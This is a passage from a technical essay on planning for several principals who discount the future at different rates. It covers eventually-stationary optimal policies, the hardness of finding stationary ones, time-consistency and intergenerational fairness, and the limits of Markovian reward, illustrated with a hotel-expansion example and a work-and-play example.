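3. For every other principal i, find the range B_i, which is the largest gap in any state between the best and the worst value that a policy can give that principal.
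4. Take N to be the first n for which ε is greater than the sum of (γ_i/γ₁)ⁿ · B_i over the other principals.

To see why this works, suppose an optimal plan takes an action at some step n ≥ N that is suboptimal for the patient principal. If we replace the plan from that step on with the patient principal's best policy, that principal gains at least γ₁ⁿ · ε, discounted to the start, and the others together lose at most the sum of γ_iⁿ · B_i. Dividing both amounts by γ₁ⁿ gives the comparison in step 4, so the gain exceeds the loss and the original plan wasn't optimal.

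In the work-and-play example, the work objective is the patient one. A day of play lowers its value by 3 − 0.9 · 3 = 0.3, so ε = 0.3. The play objective has value 1 if the agent plays forever and 0 if it works forever, so its range is 1. The ratio of the discount factors is 5/9, whose first three powers are 0.556, 0.309 and 0.171. Only the third is below 0.3, so N = 3, and the agent should certainly work from the fourth day on.

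The best plan switches to work after one day. The bound is loose here because it covers the case where a single action decides whether the play objective gets everything or nothing, whereas a day of play adds only 0.5 to that objective. In the hotel example, the bound is exact. Alice loses 0.67 if the agent carries on for a year, and Bob's range is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Relative to Alice's loss, Bob's range halves each year, from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.625, which is below 0.67. So N = 2, which is when the agent should expand.

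Backward induction finds the rest of the plan. It starts at step N, where the future is already settled, and works back to the start one step at a time, picking the best action for each state. In the work-and-play example, working from the fourth day on contributes 2.187 to the total. Going backwards, the agent picks work for the third and second days and play for the first, which brings the total to 3.20.

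Carmon also describes a cruder method, planning optimally up to a distant date and doing anything afterwards. In this example, this requires planning 55 days ahead to guarantee a total within 0.01 of the best, because what comes after the 54th day is still worth just over 0.01 under the work objective. With the bound, three days of planning are enough to find the exact optimum.

### When the most patient principal is indifferent

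If several actions are equally good for the most patient principal, the algorithm keeps only those actions, solves the reduced problem for the next most patient principal, and continues until one action is left in each state or no principals remain.

If Alice's discount factor were 4/7, she wouldn't care when the hotel expanded. Bob's preference would then decide, and the best plan would be never to expand, even though he is the less patient owner.

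Carmon points out that changing Alice's factor very slightly, to give her a preference and avoid this extra work, makes the smallest mistake tiny and N very large. For the hotel, the smallest mistake is 7γ − 4, where γ is Alice's factor. With γ = 2/3 the agent waits two years, with γ = 0.6 it waits four, and with γ = 0.572 it waits twelve. As γ falls towards 4/7, the wait grows without limit.

If the principals receive identical rewards and differ only in patience, the algorithm needs to consider at most 2S − 1 of the principals to break ties in an MDP with S states, as *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) shows. The difference in value between two stationary policies, as a function of the discount factor, is a ratio of polynomials. Its numerator has degree at most 2S − 2, so it can't be zero at 2S − 1 different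 discount factors unless it is zero everywhere. In the two-state hotel, if three owners with different discount factors were all indifferent between two policies, an owner with any other discount factor would be too.

### Counting the gain from each departure

Bahmani and colleagues use the same principle but measure the stakes action by action. They first find the long-term policy, which is the most patient principal's best policy, with ties broken by the others in order of patience. Then they calculate what each principal would gain or lose if the agent departed from it for a single step. Let V_i(s) be the value of the long-term policy to principal i in state s. Taking action a at the first step and returning to the long-term policy afterwards changes that principal's value by

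Δ_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ_i · E V_i(s′) − V_i(s).

If the agent makes the same departure after j steps, the change, discounted to the start, is γ_i^j · Δ_i(s, a). The value of any plan is the value of the long-term policy plus the expected sum of these discounted changes over all steps and principals. This holds even if the agent departs many times, because the V_i terms from successive steps cancel in the sum, leaving only the first one and the rewards.

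In the work and play example, the long-term policy is to work, which is worth 3 to the work objective and nothing to the play objective. Playing instead changes the sum of the two by 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.20 on the first day and by 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02 on the second. The agent therefore plays on the first day and works from then on, for a total of 3 + 0.20 = 3.20.

The long-term policy for the hotel is to expand, which is worth 11 to Alice and 2 to Bob. The table shows what another year in the old state would add, in millions of dollars, valued from the start.

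| Years already waited | Change for Alice | Change for Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 | +1.67 | +1.00 |
| 1 | −0.44 | +0.56 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.30 | +0.19 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.20 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

The agent should wait as long as the sum is positive, which means two years. The total is 13 + 1.00 + 0.11 = 14.11. (The appendix to the paper rounds the two gains up to 1.2 and gives 14.2.)

With two principals, the number of steps for which a departure can pay has a simple formula. If the departure gives the impatient principal g and costs the patient one l at the first step, it stops paying after

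ln(g/l) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

steps, rounded up. This gives 0.87 for work and play, so one day, and 1.32 for the hotel, so two years. Because of the logarithm, the plan is not very sensitive to the aggregation weights. Doubling Bob's weight makes the agent wait three years instead of two, and each further doubling adds just one more year.

With more principals, it is harder to decide when to stop looking. Suppose three principals have discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a departure at the first step would change their values by −1, +3 and −3. The sum is −1, so the departure isn't worthwhile. One step later, the changes are −0.9, +2.4 and −0.3, and the sum is +1.2. The sum becomes positive because the least patient principal's loss has shrunk by 90%, while the middle principal's gain has shrunk by only 20%.

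Bahmani and colleagues' stopping test therefore uses running totals, starting from the most patient principal. Here these are −1, +2 and −1, and the positive one shows that the departure could still be worthwhile later. They prove that once no running total is positive for any action in any state, none will be positive again. In this example that takes ten steps.

The computer then solves the problem up to that step by backward induction, using the summed changes as rewards with no further discounting. It can't choose departures by their immediate gain or loss alone, because one that loses a little now may lead to a state where a later departure gains more.

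In many problems, including two of the paper's four worked examples, the agent should follow the most patient principal's policy from the start. In another example, with discount factors of 0.88 and 0.15, departing from that policy once, early on, raises the total from 117.64 to 122.33.

### How the work grows with the problem

Computing time depends mainly on how many steps the algorithm unrolls before the stopping test succeeds. Bahmani and colleagues prove that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the problem if the discount factors are "reasonably spaced", meaning that 1/(γ₁/γ₂ − 1) is itself at most polynomial for any two neighbouring factors. The best plan then takes polynomial time to compute. Factors rounded to three decimal places meet this condition. Even with factors as close as 0.999 and 0.998, a departure that gains a hundred times what it loses stops being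 worthwhile after about 4,600 steps.

When factors are much closer than that, the number of steps can become very large. The paper's example uses factors of n/(2n − 1) and (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which both approach 1/2 as n grows. At n = 10 they are 0.526 and 0.524, and the computer has to unroll 762 steps. At n = 100 they differ by about 0.00003, and the number of steps rises to 120,324. At n = 1,000 the same formula gives about 16.6 million (the paper prints a figure ten times as large). Each tenfold increase in n adds only one digit to n, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

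Most of those steps, however, have very little effect on the plan's value. With a factor of 0.526, a reward that arrives after fifty steps counts for about a hundred-trillionth of its undiscounted value. A designer who can tolerate a tiny error could stop there and ignore the remaining 712 steps. The explosion makes the exact optimum hard to find, but Carmon's cruder method avoids it unless the most patient principal's factor is extremely close to 1.

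Bahmani and colleagues also timed a Python implementation on an ordinary desktop computer, using randomly generated MDPs with two actions per state. They varied one feature of the problem at a time.

| What varied | Range | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 2 to 2,000 | Two principals, factors 0.9 and 0.3 | Time grew linearly |
| Number of principals | 2 to 101 | 30 states, factors evenly spaced from 0.99 to 0.05 | Time grew roughly linearly |
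| Ratio of the two factors | 1.32 to 16 | 30 states, two principals | Time fell from about 0.3 to 0.01 seconds |

They also ran a few larger problems, with six principals and up to 100,000 states. In these, the slowest part was solving each principal's ordinary MDP, and the growth they report covers only the remaining work. An agent that served only one principal would have to solve one such MDP anyway.

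The ratios in the last row of the table are large compared with the ratio of 1.04 between factors of 0.99 and 0.95. The runs with many principals are a better test of close factors, because 101 evenly spaced factors are less than 0.01 apart. None of the experiments measured how much value the time-dependent plans gained over stationary ones, so they show that the method is computationally feasible but not how often it is worth using.

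### What a stationary policy gives up

A designer might still prefer a stationary policy because it is simpler to run and inspect. In the hotel example, the best stationary policy expands with probability about 0.19 each year and is worth 13.68. This is only slightly better than expanding with probability 1/4, and it is worth about $440,000 less than the best plan.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose the play objective in the work-and-play example has a discount factor of 0.01 and gets 0.99 from each day of play, while the work objective has a discount factor of 0.99 and gets 0.01 from each day of work. Playing forever is then worth 1, as is working forever or choosing between the two each day with a coin toss, whatever the odds. Playing once and then working forever is worth 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, because almost all of the play objective's value comes from the first day, and the work objective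 loses only 1% of its value by starting a day late. A stationary policy therefore gets only about half of what is available.

With two principals and no negative rewards, the best memoryless policy is at worst half as valuable as the best plan. No plan can be worth more than the sum of the two principals' individual maximums, and a memoryless policy that is best for the principal with the larger maximum gets at least half of that sum. With n principals, the same argument guarantees only 1/n of the best plan's value.

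The guarantee no longer holds when rewards can be negative. Bahmani and colleagues build a small investment problem in which two principals receive identical rewards but have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4. Investing gives each principal a reward of −1 once and then +1 per step forever, while refusing gives +1 once and then −1 per step forever. The patient principal favours investing and the impatient one favours refusing. If the choice comes at step 2, refusing narrowly gives the higher sum of their discounted rewards, but if it comes at step 3, investing gives the higher sum.

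If the agent is equally likely to face the choice at either step, it can expect 0.0043 with a clock. Without one, it has to treat both steps alike and can expect at most 0.0017, about 40% as much.

Bahmani and colleagues link many copies of the same small problem to encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science, and so show that the best stationary policy is hard to find. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each listing three variables or negated variables, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes at least one item in every clause true. In the encoding, every variable and every negated variable has its own investment state, and a random first move sends the agent towards either a variable or a clause.

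From a variable, the agent picks the investment state of the variable or of its negation and arrives at step 2, when it should refuse. From a clause, it picks the investment state of one of the clause's three literals and arrives at step 3, when it should invest. An agent with a clock can do both, but a stationary agent has to choose which states to invest in regardless of the step. To match the agent with the clock, it must refuse in at least one of the two states for every variable and invest in at least one of the three states for every clause. This is possible exactly when the formula has a solution, which is found by setting the literals whose states invest to true.

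Deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given total is therefore NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This holds even with only two principals whose rewards are identical or exactly opposed, and whether or not the policy may randomize. Restricting the agent to stationary policies makes the designer's problem harder because backward induction can treat each date separately, whereas a stationary policy must use the same rule on every visit to a state. When the principals' discount factors are well spaced, letting the policy depend on time gives a better total and makes the policy easier to compute.

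### Guarantees for individual principals

So far the agent has maximized a sum, which may leave one principal with very little. A designer could instead require a minimum for each principal. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any plan meets such requirements, there is an optimal plan that is again stationary after some step. Before that step the plan may have to randomize, but this adds at most as many extra actions as there are requirements.

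Suppose the hotel's agent has to secure at least 4.3 for Bob. Waiting two years gives him 4.22 and waiting three gives him 4.41. Because there is only one requirement, the best plan needs only one randomized choice, at a single date. The agent waits two years, then expands with probability 0.58 and otherwise expands a year later. Bob gets exactly 4.3, and the sum falls only from 14.11 to 14.06.

*Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak, 2013) studies the related problem of reaching a fixed target for every objective. When each objective has its own constant discount factor, the agent may need both memory and randomization, but here too it no longer needs memory after a certain number of steps.

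Chatterjee and colleagues also let each objective's discount factor vary by state, and the pattern may then not hold. If Alice is more patient than Bob in some states and less patient in others, the ratio of their weights can rise as well as fall. They show that an agent may then need unlimited memory to reach its targets, even if nothing in the environment is random. In environments without randomness, finite memory is enough if every discount factor has the form 1/n for a whole number n and the agent doesn't randomize.

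### Principals who do not discount at a constant rate

A perfectly patient principal, who cares only about long-run average reward, causes a different difficulty. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* combines a discounted reward with a long-run average and finds that randomized stationary policies can beat deterministic ones, and that policies that change over time can beat both. Feinberg and Shwartz add that such a combination may have no best plan.

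This happens in the work-and-play example if the work objective counts its average daily reward instead of a discounted sum. Playing for n days and then working gives the play objective 1 − 0.5ⁿ and the work objective an average of 0.3, however large n is. Each extra day of play raises the total, which approaches 1.3 without reaching it. But an agent that always adds another day of play never works, so its total is only 1.

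Some principals discount at a rate that falls as the delay grows. Carmon and Shwartz extend the algorithm to discount functions that are sums, possibly infinite, of exponentials. The algorithm treats each exponential term as a separate principal, and the best plan still eventually becomes stationary.

Hyperbolic discounting does not fit this scheme because its one-step discount factor keeps rising towards 1, so no exponential term dominates in the long run. *Decoupling Time and Risk* handles such cases approximately. Its agent follows the true discount function up to a chosen planning horizon, then switches to a stationary policy with ordinary exponential discounting. The paper proves an upper bound on the resulting loss.

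For some discount functions, the best plan never stops switching between actions. In an example from Carmon and Shwartz, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 3, after which it can choose again in two steps, and a reward of 4, after which it must wait four. Rewards are multiplied by 0.45 per step, except that every sixth step counts double. The best plan alternates forever, taking the 4 on each double step and then the 3, which brings the agent back in time for the next double step. This plan is worth 8.19, against 8.17 for always taking the 4 and 6.79 for always taking the 3.

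Carmon also found that the more patient principal doesn't always prevail when discounting isn't exponential. In his counterexample, one principal's discount after n steps is the average of 0.75ⁿ and 0.25ⁿ, and the other's is 0.25ⁿ, so the first always discounts less. The agent can stay where it is, which gives the first principal a reward of 6 per step, or move up, which gives no immediate reward but then gives the first principal 8 per step and the second 100 per step.

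The two choices are exactly equal under the 0.75ⁿ part of the first principal's discount, so that principal's preference for staying comes entirely from the 0.25ⁿ part. That preference shrinks at the same rate as the second principal's much stronger preference for moving up, so moving up is best at every date.

All these methods assume that the agent computes one plan by the standard it holds at the start and then keeps to it. Gan and colleagues studied a game between an agent and its later selves, in which each self has to predict what the later ones will do. Solving the game therefore means finding an equilibrium among the selves. Deciding whether a given first action belongs to any such equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can decide this.

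The equilibrium can also contain choices that no decision maker would make if it controlled every step. In one of the paper's examples, the first decision maker has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later ones have 0.8. An agent with a constant factor of 0.1 would stay in the starting state, and one with a constant factor of 0.8 would move to a second state. The first decision maker would like to stay, but it foresees that the next one would then make a move that gives no reward at first. It therefore goes to a third state, which neither constant-factor agent would choose from the start.

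## What a consistent plan costs later decision makers

When the hotel's two-year wait is over, the equally weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values is again higher for waiting two more years (14.11) than for expanding at once (13.00). A consistent agent expands anyway, because by then Bob's weight is a quarter of Alice's. For anyone who still weighs the owners equally in year 2, that choice is worse by 1.11.

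In the work-and-play example, the corresponding loss is 0.20 on every day after the first. Later decision makers still get 3.00 each, compared with 1.00 under daily replanning.

### The first date decides everything

Pitis suggests thinking of each step as a separate decision maker, or generation, with its own ranking of possible futures. Dynamic consistency then amounts to a first-period dictatorship, because the first generation's ranking settles all later choices. That ranking takes both Alice and Bob into account, so neither principal is the dictator.

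The idea goes back to Ferejohn and Page (1978), who concluded in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice* that discounting fails a test of fairness "in a surprisingly strong fashion". They treated an infinite sequence of generations as voters and asked which rules could combine the generations' rankings into one. Bossert and Suzumura (2010) restate their theorem in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*. If a rule meets the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on voting and is also stationary, so that putting the same first period in front of two streams never changes their ranking, then the collective ranking must follow every strict preference of the first generation.

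Ferejohn and Page left open whether any such rule exists. Packel proved in 1980 that none does, and Bossert and Suzumura give a short proof from weaker assumptions. Suppose odd-numbered generations want tea in their own period and even-numbered ones want coffee. The first generation also prefers tea in period three, but only as a tie-break. Everyone then prefers the stream "tea, coffee, tea, coffee, …" to "coffee, tea, coffee, tea, …". Adding one period of coffee to the front of both streams reverses this preference. Every generation from the second on now gets the drink it wants only in the second stream. The first generation gets coffee either way, but it prefers the second stream because that one has tea in period three. A stationary rule must still rank the first stream higher, even though everyone now prefers the second.

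Bossert and Suzumura think this version of stationarity is too strong, because it still counts the first generation's preferences after removing the first period. They propose removing those preferences as well. When each generation cares only about its own period, their version and standard conditions together allow only one kind of rule, in which the first generation decides, the second breaks its ties, the third breaks any that remain, and so on.

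These theorems do not apply directly to an agent with changing weights, because such an agent is consistent but not stationary. Its starting weights determine its later steps because the update rule computes every later weight from them.

### How an impatient principal loses influence

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 and equal starting weights, the impatient principal's relative weight shrinks by a factor of 1.1 at every step. It is 0.39 after 10 steps and less than 0.01 after 50.

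If the principals divide goods among themselves, their consumption follows the weights. Pakhnin describes Bewley's 1982 result that in every efficient division, everyone except the most patient person ends up consuming next to nothing, even if the difference in patience is tiny. Pakhnin concludes that efficiency becomes a problematic standard when people differ in patience. Alice and Bob share whatever the hotel pays, so neither can end up with next to nothing in this way, but the agent's choices still come to depend almost entirely on Alice's wishes.

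Heal and Millner see the same tendency as an advantage. *Discounting under Disagreement* (2013) shows that a group managing a common resource efficiently must have a discount rate that falls toward the lowest rate among its members. *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy* applies such a rate to the US government's estimates of the social cost of carbon and calls it an attractive compromise between competing ethical positions. The falling rate lets impatient members influence decisions about the near future and leaves decisions about the distant future to patient members.

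### Is the loss unfair?

One answer is that impatient principals would choose the same thing for themselves. Suppose the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune that earns no interest. Ada's discount factor is 0.9 a year, Bertha's is 0.99, and each twin's satisfaction is the logarithm of her spending. Ada then does best by spending 10% of her remaining money each year, and Bertha by spending 1%. At first Ada spends ten times as much as Bertha. After ten years Ada has 35% of her share left and Bertha has 90%, and after 25 years Ada is spending less than Bertha.

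A planner with updated weights would choose exactly this spending if it gave Ada ten times Bertha's weight at the start. Ada's relative weight then falls at the same rate as her relative spending, but in return she has already had the early spending she wanted.

Restoring equal weights later would favour the impatient person. Millner and Heal show that a planner who keeps the weights constant at every date acts as if the weight on each person's lifetime utility grew over time, fastest for the most impatient. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the impatient person's lifetime utility would count 117 times as much as the patient person's after 50 steps.

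A principal can also lose influence without getting anything in return. Suppose nothing the agent does in its first 50 steps matters to either principal. It then chooses between a reward of 1 for the impatient principal and 0.01 for the patient one. The impatient principal's relative weight is by then 0.0085, so the agent chooses the 0.01 for the patient principal. This is the correct choice as judged from the start, when the first reward is worth 0.0052 to the impatient principal and the second is worth 0.0061 to the patient one. But at step 50 the impatient principal still cares about the present as much as it did at the start, and it has had no earlier benefits to make up for the loss.

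Ada's case is therefore a poor guide when the early steps offer few options or when the later steps affect different people.

### The date from which the weights count

The plan depends on when the hotel owners' weights are equal. If they are equal in year 0, the agent expands in year 2. If they are equal in year 3, Bob starts with eight times Alice's weight, and the agent expands in year 5. If they were equal when the owners bought the hotel, two years before they switched the agent on, Bob starts with a quarter of Alice's weight, and the agent expands immediately.

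Two identical agents that started at different times can therefore make different decisions for the same hotel and owners on the same date. In year 2, an agent that has been running since year 0 expands the hotel, while a new agent with equal weights would wait two more years.

This gives Bob a reason to ask for the agent to be replaced just before the expansion. Restarting would raise the value of his future from 2.00 to 4.22 and lower Alice's from 11.00 to 9.89. A designer who wants a consistent plan has to decide whether reinstalling or upgrading the agent also resets the weights.

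### New principals and changed minds

The update rule does not determine the weight of a principal who joins later. Suppose two founders with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 both start with a weight of 1, and the aggregate discount factor is 0.99. The patient founder's weight stays at 1, while the impatient founder's shrinks at each step. If a newcomer who also has a factor of 0.9 joins after 50 steps with a weight of 1, the newcomer counts 117 times as much as the impatient founder.

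Millner and Heal describe a consistent way to include people who are born later. The planner adds up everyone's lifetime utility, discounting each person's from their own birth and applying a weight fixed in advance for every person in every generation. But the planner has to disregard what people now alive think about the importance of later generations, because the weights already determine how much those generations count.

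The conflict is sharper if Bob's preferences change. Suppose that after one year he becomes as patient as Alice. Expanding at once is now worth $11.00 million to each owner, and waiting another year is worth $10.33 million. An agent bound by its first ranking would still wait, which would cost each owner $0.67 million to satisfy a preference that neither of them still holds. If the agent uses Bob's new preference instead, it expands at once and violates its first ranking.

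A unanimity rule would handle this case. In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner point out that an efficient first plan survives if every change needs everyone's consent, because any change would make someone worse off. Alice could therefore stop Bob from delaying the expansion in year 2, but the two could bring it forward if both came to prefer that. The plan agreed at the first date still has an advantage, since it remains in force until everyone wants to change it.

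### Giving every date a say

The agent could instead count the preferences of all later decision makers from the start. Pitis considers a sum that gives each generation's ranking a positive weight. With infinitely many generations, the weights must shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If they halve each time, the first ten generations get 99.9% of the weight. When utilities are bounded, some finite number of early generations therefore decides any strict comparison. Pitis calls this "not much better" than a first-period dictatorship.

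Feng and Ke studied a similar sum in 2018. As Pakhnin explains, they require the planner to follow a shared preference only if everyone in every generation has it. The planner can then use one constant discount factor, provided it is higher than the most patient person's.

In the work-and-play example, a factor of 0.95 meets this condition. Discounting each reward by 0.95^t is the same as adding up the values of both objectives on every day, with a weight of 1 on the first day and smaller positive weights on later days. After t days, these weights are 0.45 · 0.95^(t−1) for play and 0.05 · 0.95^(t−1) for work. With a factor below 0.9, the later weights for work would be negative.

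Over all days, the weights add up to 10 for play and 2 for work. Multiplying play's reward by 0.2 makes the totals equal, and the agent then works from the first day. This agent needs only a Markovian reward, but it may act against a preference that all its principals now share if one of them would disagree later.

Pitis also considers optimizing the average value over time,

J(π) = Σ d_π(s) · V_π(s), summed over the states,

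where d_π(s) is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state s under the stationary policy π. The work-and-play example has only one state, so J is just the value of the policy, and working forever is best at 3.00.

Pitis objects that this violates the Pareto principle, because playing once and then working raises the first decision maker's value to 3.20 and leaves every later decision maker's at 3.00. The principle applies here to decision makers at different dates rather than to the objectives, since the work objective loses from the day of play. Allowing time-dependent plans doesn't solve the problem, because no finite number of days changes an average over endless days. Playing for a thousand days before working would also average 3.00, but would give the first decision maker only about 1.00.

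The Pareto principle and equal treatment also conflict outside this example. In one world, only the even-numbered generations are well off; in another, the first generation is well off too. The Pareto principle ranks the second world higher. But both worlds have infinitely many well-off and badly-off generations, so rearranging the generations turns one world into the other, and full equal treatment ranks them the same.

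Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that a conflict remains even if equal treatment is required only when finitely many generations are rearranged, as long as the ranking can be represented numerically. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) traces such results to Diamond's 1965 work.

Suppose a continuous ranking of wellbeing streams places a stream higher whenever any generation gains. *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* (Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra, 2020) shows that if the ranking is also stationary, then whenever it places one stream strictly above another and both settle towards a limit, events after some finite date cannot reverse that order. For example, let wellbeing run from 0 to 1 and the discount factor be 0.9. Then 0.6 for 23 generations followed by 0 forever ranks above 0.5 for 23 generations followed by 1 forever.

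In 1996, Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise that adds the stream's long-run limit to the discounted sum. If the limit gets one fifth of the total weight, the second stream ranks higher no matter how late the change comes. But this ranking is not stationary, so it cannot be both time invariant and dynamically consistent.

### Committing for N steps

Pitis proposes two compromises. Both rely on discounting, which makes the distant future nearly worthless to the first decision maker. The simpler one, N-step commitment, resets all accumulated factors to 1 every N steps, so each group of N steps has its own first-period dictator.

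In the work-and-play example, the agent then plays on the first day of every group and works on the other days. The table shows the equally weighted value of the future on the first day and its average over all days.

| Reset | Value on the first day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every 5 days | 2.78 | 2.60 |
| Every 10 days | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Every 30 days | 3.19 | 2.93 |
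| Never | 3.20 | 3.00 |

Resetting every 30 days barely reduces the first decision maker's value, but it also lowers the average for later ones. Those at the start of a group gain, while most of the others lose. The decision maker on day 27 does worst, with a value of 2.83, because the next day of play is close enough to reduce the value of work but too far away to matter under the play objective. Later decision makers as a whole are therefore better off without resets if preferences stay the same, and the reason to reset is that preferences may change.

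N must also be long enough for the agent to carry out its plans. If the hotel's agent resets every two years, Bob regains his full weight just as the expansion is due, so the agent waits again and never expands. Three years is enough. An agent that anticipated its own resets would need an equilibrium policy among its successive selves. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) studies such policies.

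### Mixing old weights with new ones

Pitis's second proposal, historical discounting, replaces sudden resets with a gradual loss of influence for past preferences. At each step, the new factor is

η · [ y_i · γ_i/γ_Σ ] + (1 − η) · w_i,

where y_i is the old factor, w_i is the weight that the current decision maker would give principal i, and η is a number from 0 to 1. At η = 1 the agent is fully consistent, and at η = 0 it uses only current weights.

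For any η below 1, an impatient principal keeps some influence. For example, if the principals' discount factors are 0.99 and 0.9, the aggregate discount is 0.99, the current weights are 1 and η = 0.99, the impatient principal's weight levels off at 0.10 instead of falling towards zero.

Pitis tests the rule on a work-and-play agent. At first the agent values play as before, with a discount factor of 0.5. Over ten steps, this gradually shifts to a preference for occasional play, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the new preference, a day of play earns a reward of 0.5 only if the agent has not played in the previous nine days. The weight on work stays at 1. Pitis reports the plans and how much each is worth to the first decision maker. The last column gives the value of the same plans from step 10 on, judged by the new preferences.

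| η | Plan | Value to the first decision maker | Value at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 | 3.201 |
| 0.30 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 | 3.201 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 | 3.249 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 | 3.181 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.163 | 3.070 |
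| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 | 3.004 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 | 3.000 |

Ignoring the past completely is worse at both dates than η = 0.5, because the extra days of early play also delay the start of the new kind of play. Above 0.5, the first decision maker does better and the later one does worse. At η = 0.9, the first decision maker gets 3% less than the maximum, and the agent adopts the new pattern five steps after the shift is complete. At 0.98, the first decision maker loses almost nothing, but the agent takes 41 steps to adopt the new pattern.

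Pitis describes historical discounting as Pareto efficient, but whether it is depends on η. If preferences stay the same and the aggregate discount is 0.9, an agent with η at or below 0.6 plays forever. Every decision maker then gets 1.00, whereas working forever would give each 3.00. If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, the agent usually plays for more than a day before it starts to work, and above 0.9 it always plays just once.

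These thresholds also depend on the aggregate discount. When it is 0.5, the agent plays just once for any η above 0.83. A designer who mixes old and new weights therefore has to choose the aggregate discount along with η, since together they determine how quickly later decision makers gain control.

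## What the result says about scalar reward

An agent that changes the weights it gives its principals still maximizes a sum of scalar rewards. At each step, the augmented state and the action determine one reward, the weighted sum of the principals' rewards. The theorem rules out only a combined reward that depends on just the environment's current state and the action.

Sutton's reward hypothesis refers to "a received scalar signal" without specifying what the signal may depend on. Pitis writes that the theorem pushes the hypothesis "to its limits" insofar as general tasks consist of several objectives. The hypothesis holds for Alice and Bob if the signal may depend on the past, but not if the signal may depend only on the environment's state and the action.

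The agent's choices must also depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that an agent can compute from its own observations from rewards that a designer sends from outside, already discounted. A designer who sends the rewards could keep track of the accumulated discount factors privately. In the work-and-play example, the designer would send 0.5 for play or 0.3 for work on the first day, 0.25 or 0.27 on the second, and so on, and the agent would add up the rewards. But an agent that can't tell one day from another would still get a total of at most 3.00, out of a possible 3.20.

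### Can a larger state make the problem trivial?

If the state includes the whole history, any reward that depends on the history is Markovian. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four axioms of choice under risk are then enough to make the reward hypothesis hold trivially. A sceptic could conclude that the theorem applies only when designers have left something out of the state, and that they should describe the environment more fully.

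A better description of the environment would not help, though. A state is usually considered sufficient if, once it is known, the past does not improve predictions. Suppose the hotel's boiler is more likely to fail if nobody serviced it last year. A state without the service record is then insufficient, and adding the record improves the forecast. Adding Bob's weight improves no forecast, because the hotel behaves the same way and pays each owner the same amounts whether his weight is 1 or 1/4. A state can therefore be sufficient for predicting the environment and every principal's own reward, while the combined reward still depends on the past. Pitis likewise warns that aggregation can turn a sufficient state into an insufficient one. The work-and-play example has only one state, so there is no further detail to add to its description.

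How much each owner should count depends on what the owners agreed and how long ago they agreed it, because constant discount factors shift the weights over time. The current date alone doesn't determine those weights. Two hotel agents that started in different years can face the same hotel, owners and date and still need to act differently, because they should weight the owners differently. No reward based only on the hotel, owners and date can be right for both agents.

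The sceptic can correctly answer that an agreement is also a fact about the world, so a large enough state could contain it. The theorem does not prove that every conceivable state space lacks a Markovian reward. It is useful in practice because it identifies information that a designer would otherwise have no reason to include in the state. Storing the entire history would also work, but Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that an agent could reasonably learn rewards that depend on it, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

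### Other tasks that need more than a Markovian reward

Abel and colleagues consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of sequences of a fixed length. They prove that for each type, there is an environment and a task that no Markovian reward can express. In one example, two states offer the same two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each. Two policies do this. If both are optimal and the agent passes through both states, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which repeat one action, are also optimal.

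Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues devised a polynomial-time method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one rose as the policies within a set became less alike.

The work-and-play example yields an inexpressible ranking of the third type. Even over two days, playing and then working has a higher sum of values (0.77) than playing twice (0.75) or working twice (0.57), which brings back the earlier conflict over which activity must have the higher reward. Pitis notes that this case differs from the others because each objective has an ordinary reward of its own, and the problem arises when they are combined.

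Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which now has a formal version in the proof checker Lean, implies that a ranking has a Markovian reward only if a step of delay scales every preference by the same factor. Alice's and Bob's rankings each meet this condition, but the ranking by the sum of their values does not. Combining two rankings that each have a Markovian reward can therefore produce one that has none.

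Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study objectives that share one discount factor. Their first theorem shows that if a Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on their values under several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards reproduces it too. This rules out, for instance, a Markovian reward that ranks policies by the value of the worst-off principal. When the discount factors differ, Pitis's theorem rules out most weighted sums as well.

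Their second theorem concerns risk. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2 million, and economists model this by applying a concave function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable sequences the same way, one total is just the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. So no Markovian reward's total can be a concave, risk-averse function of another's. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned.

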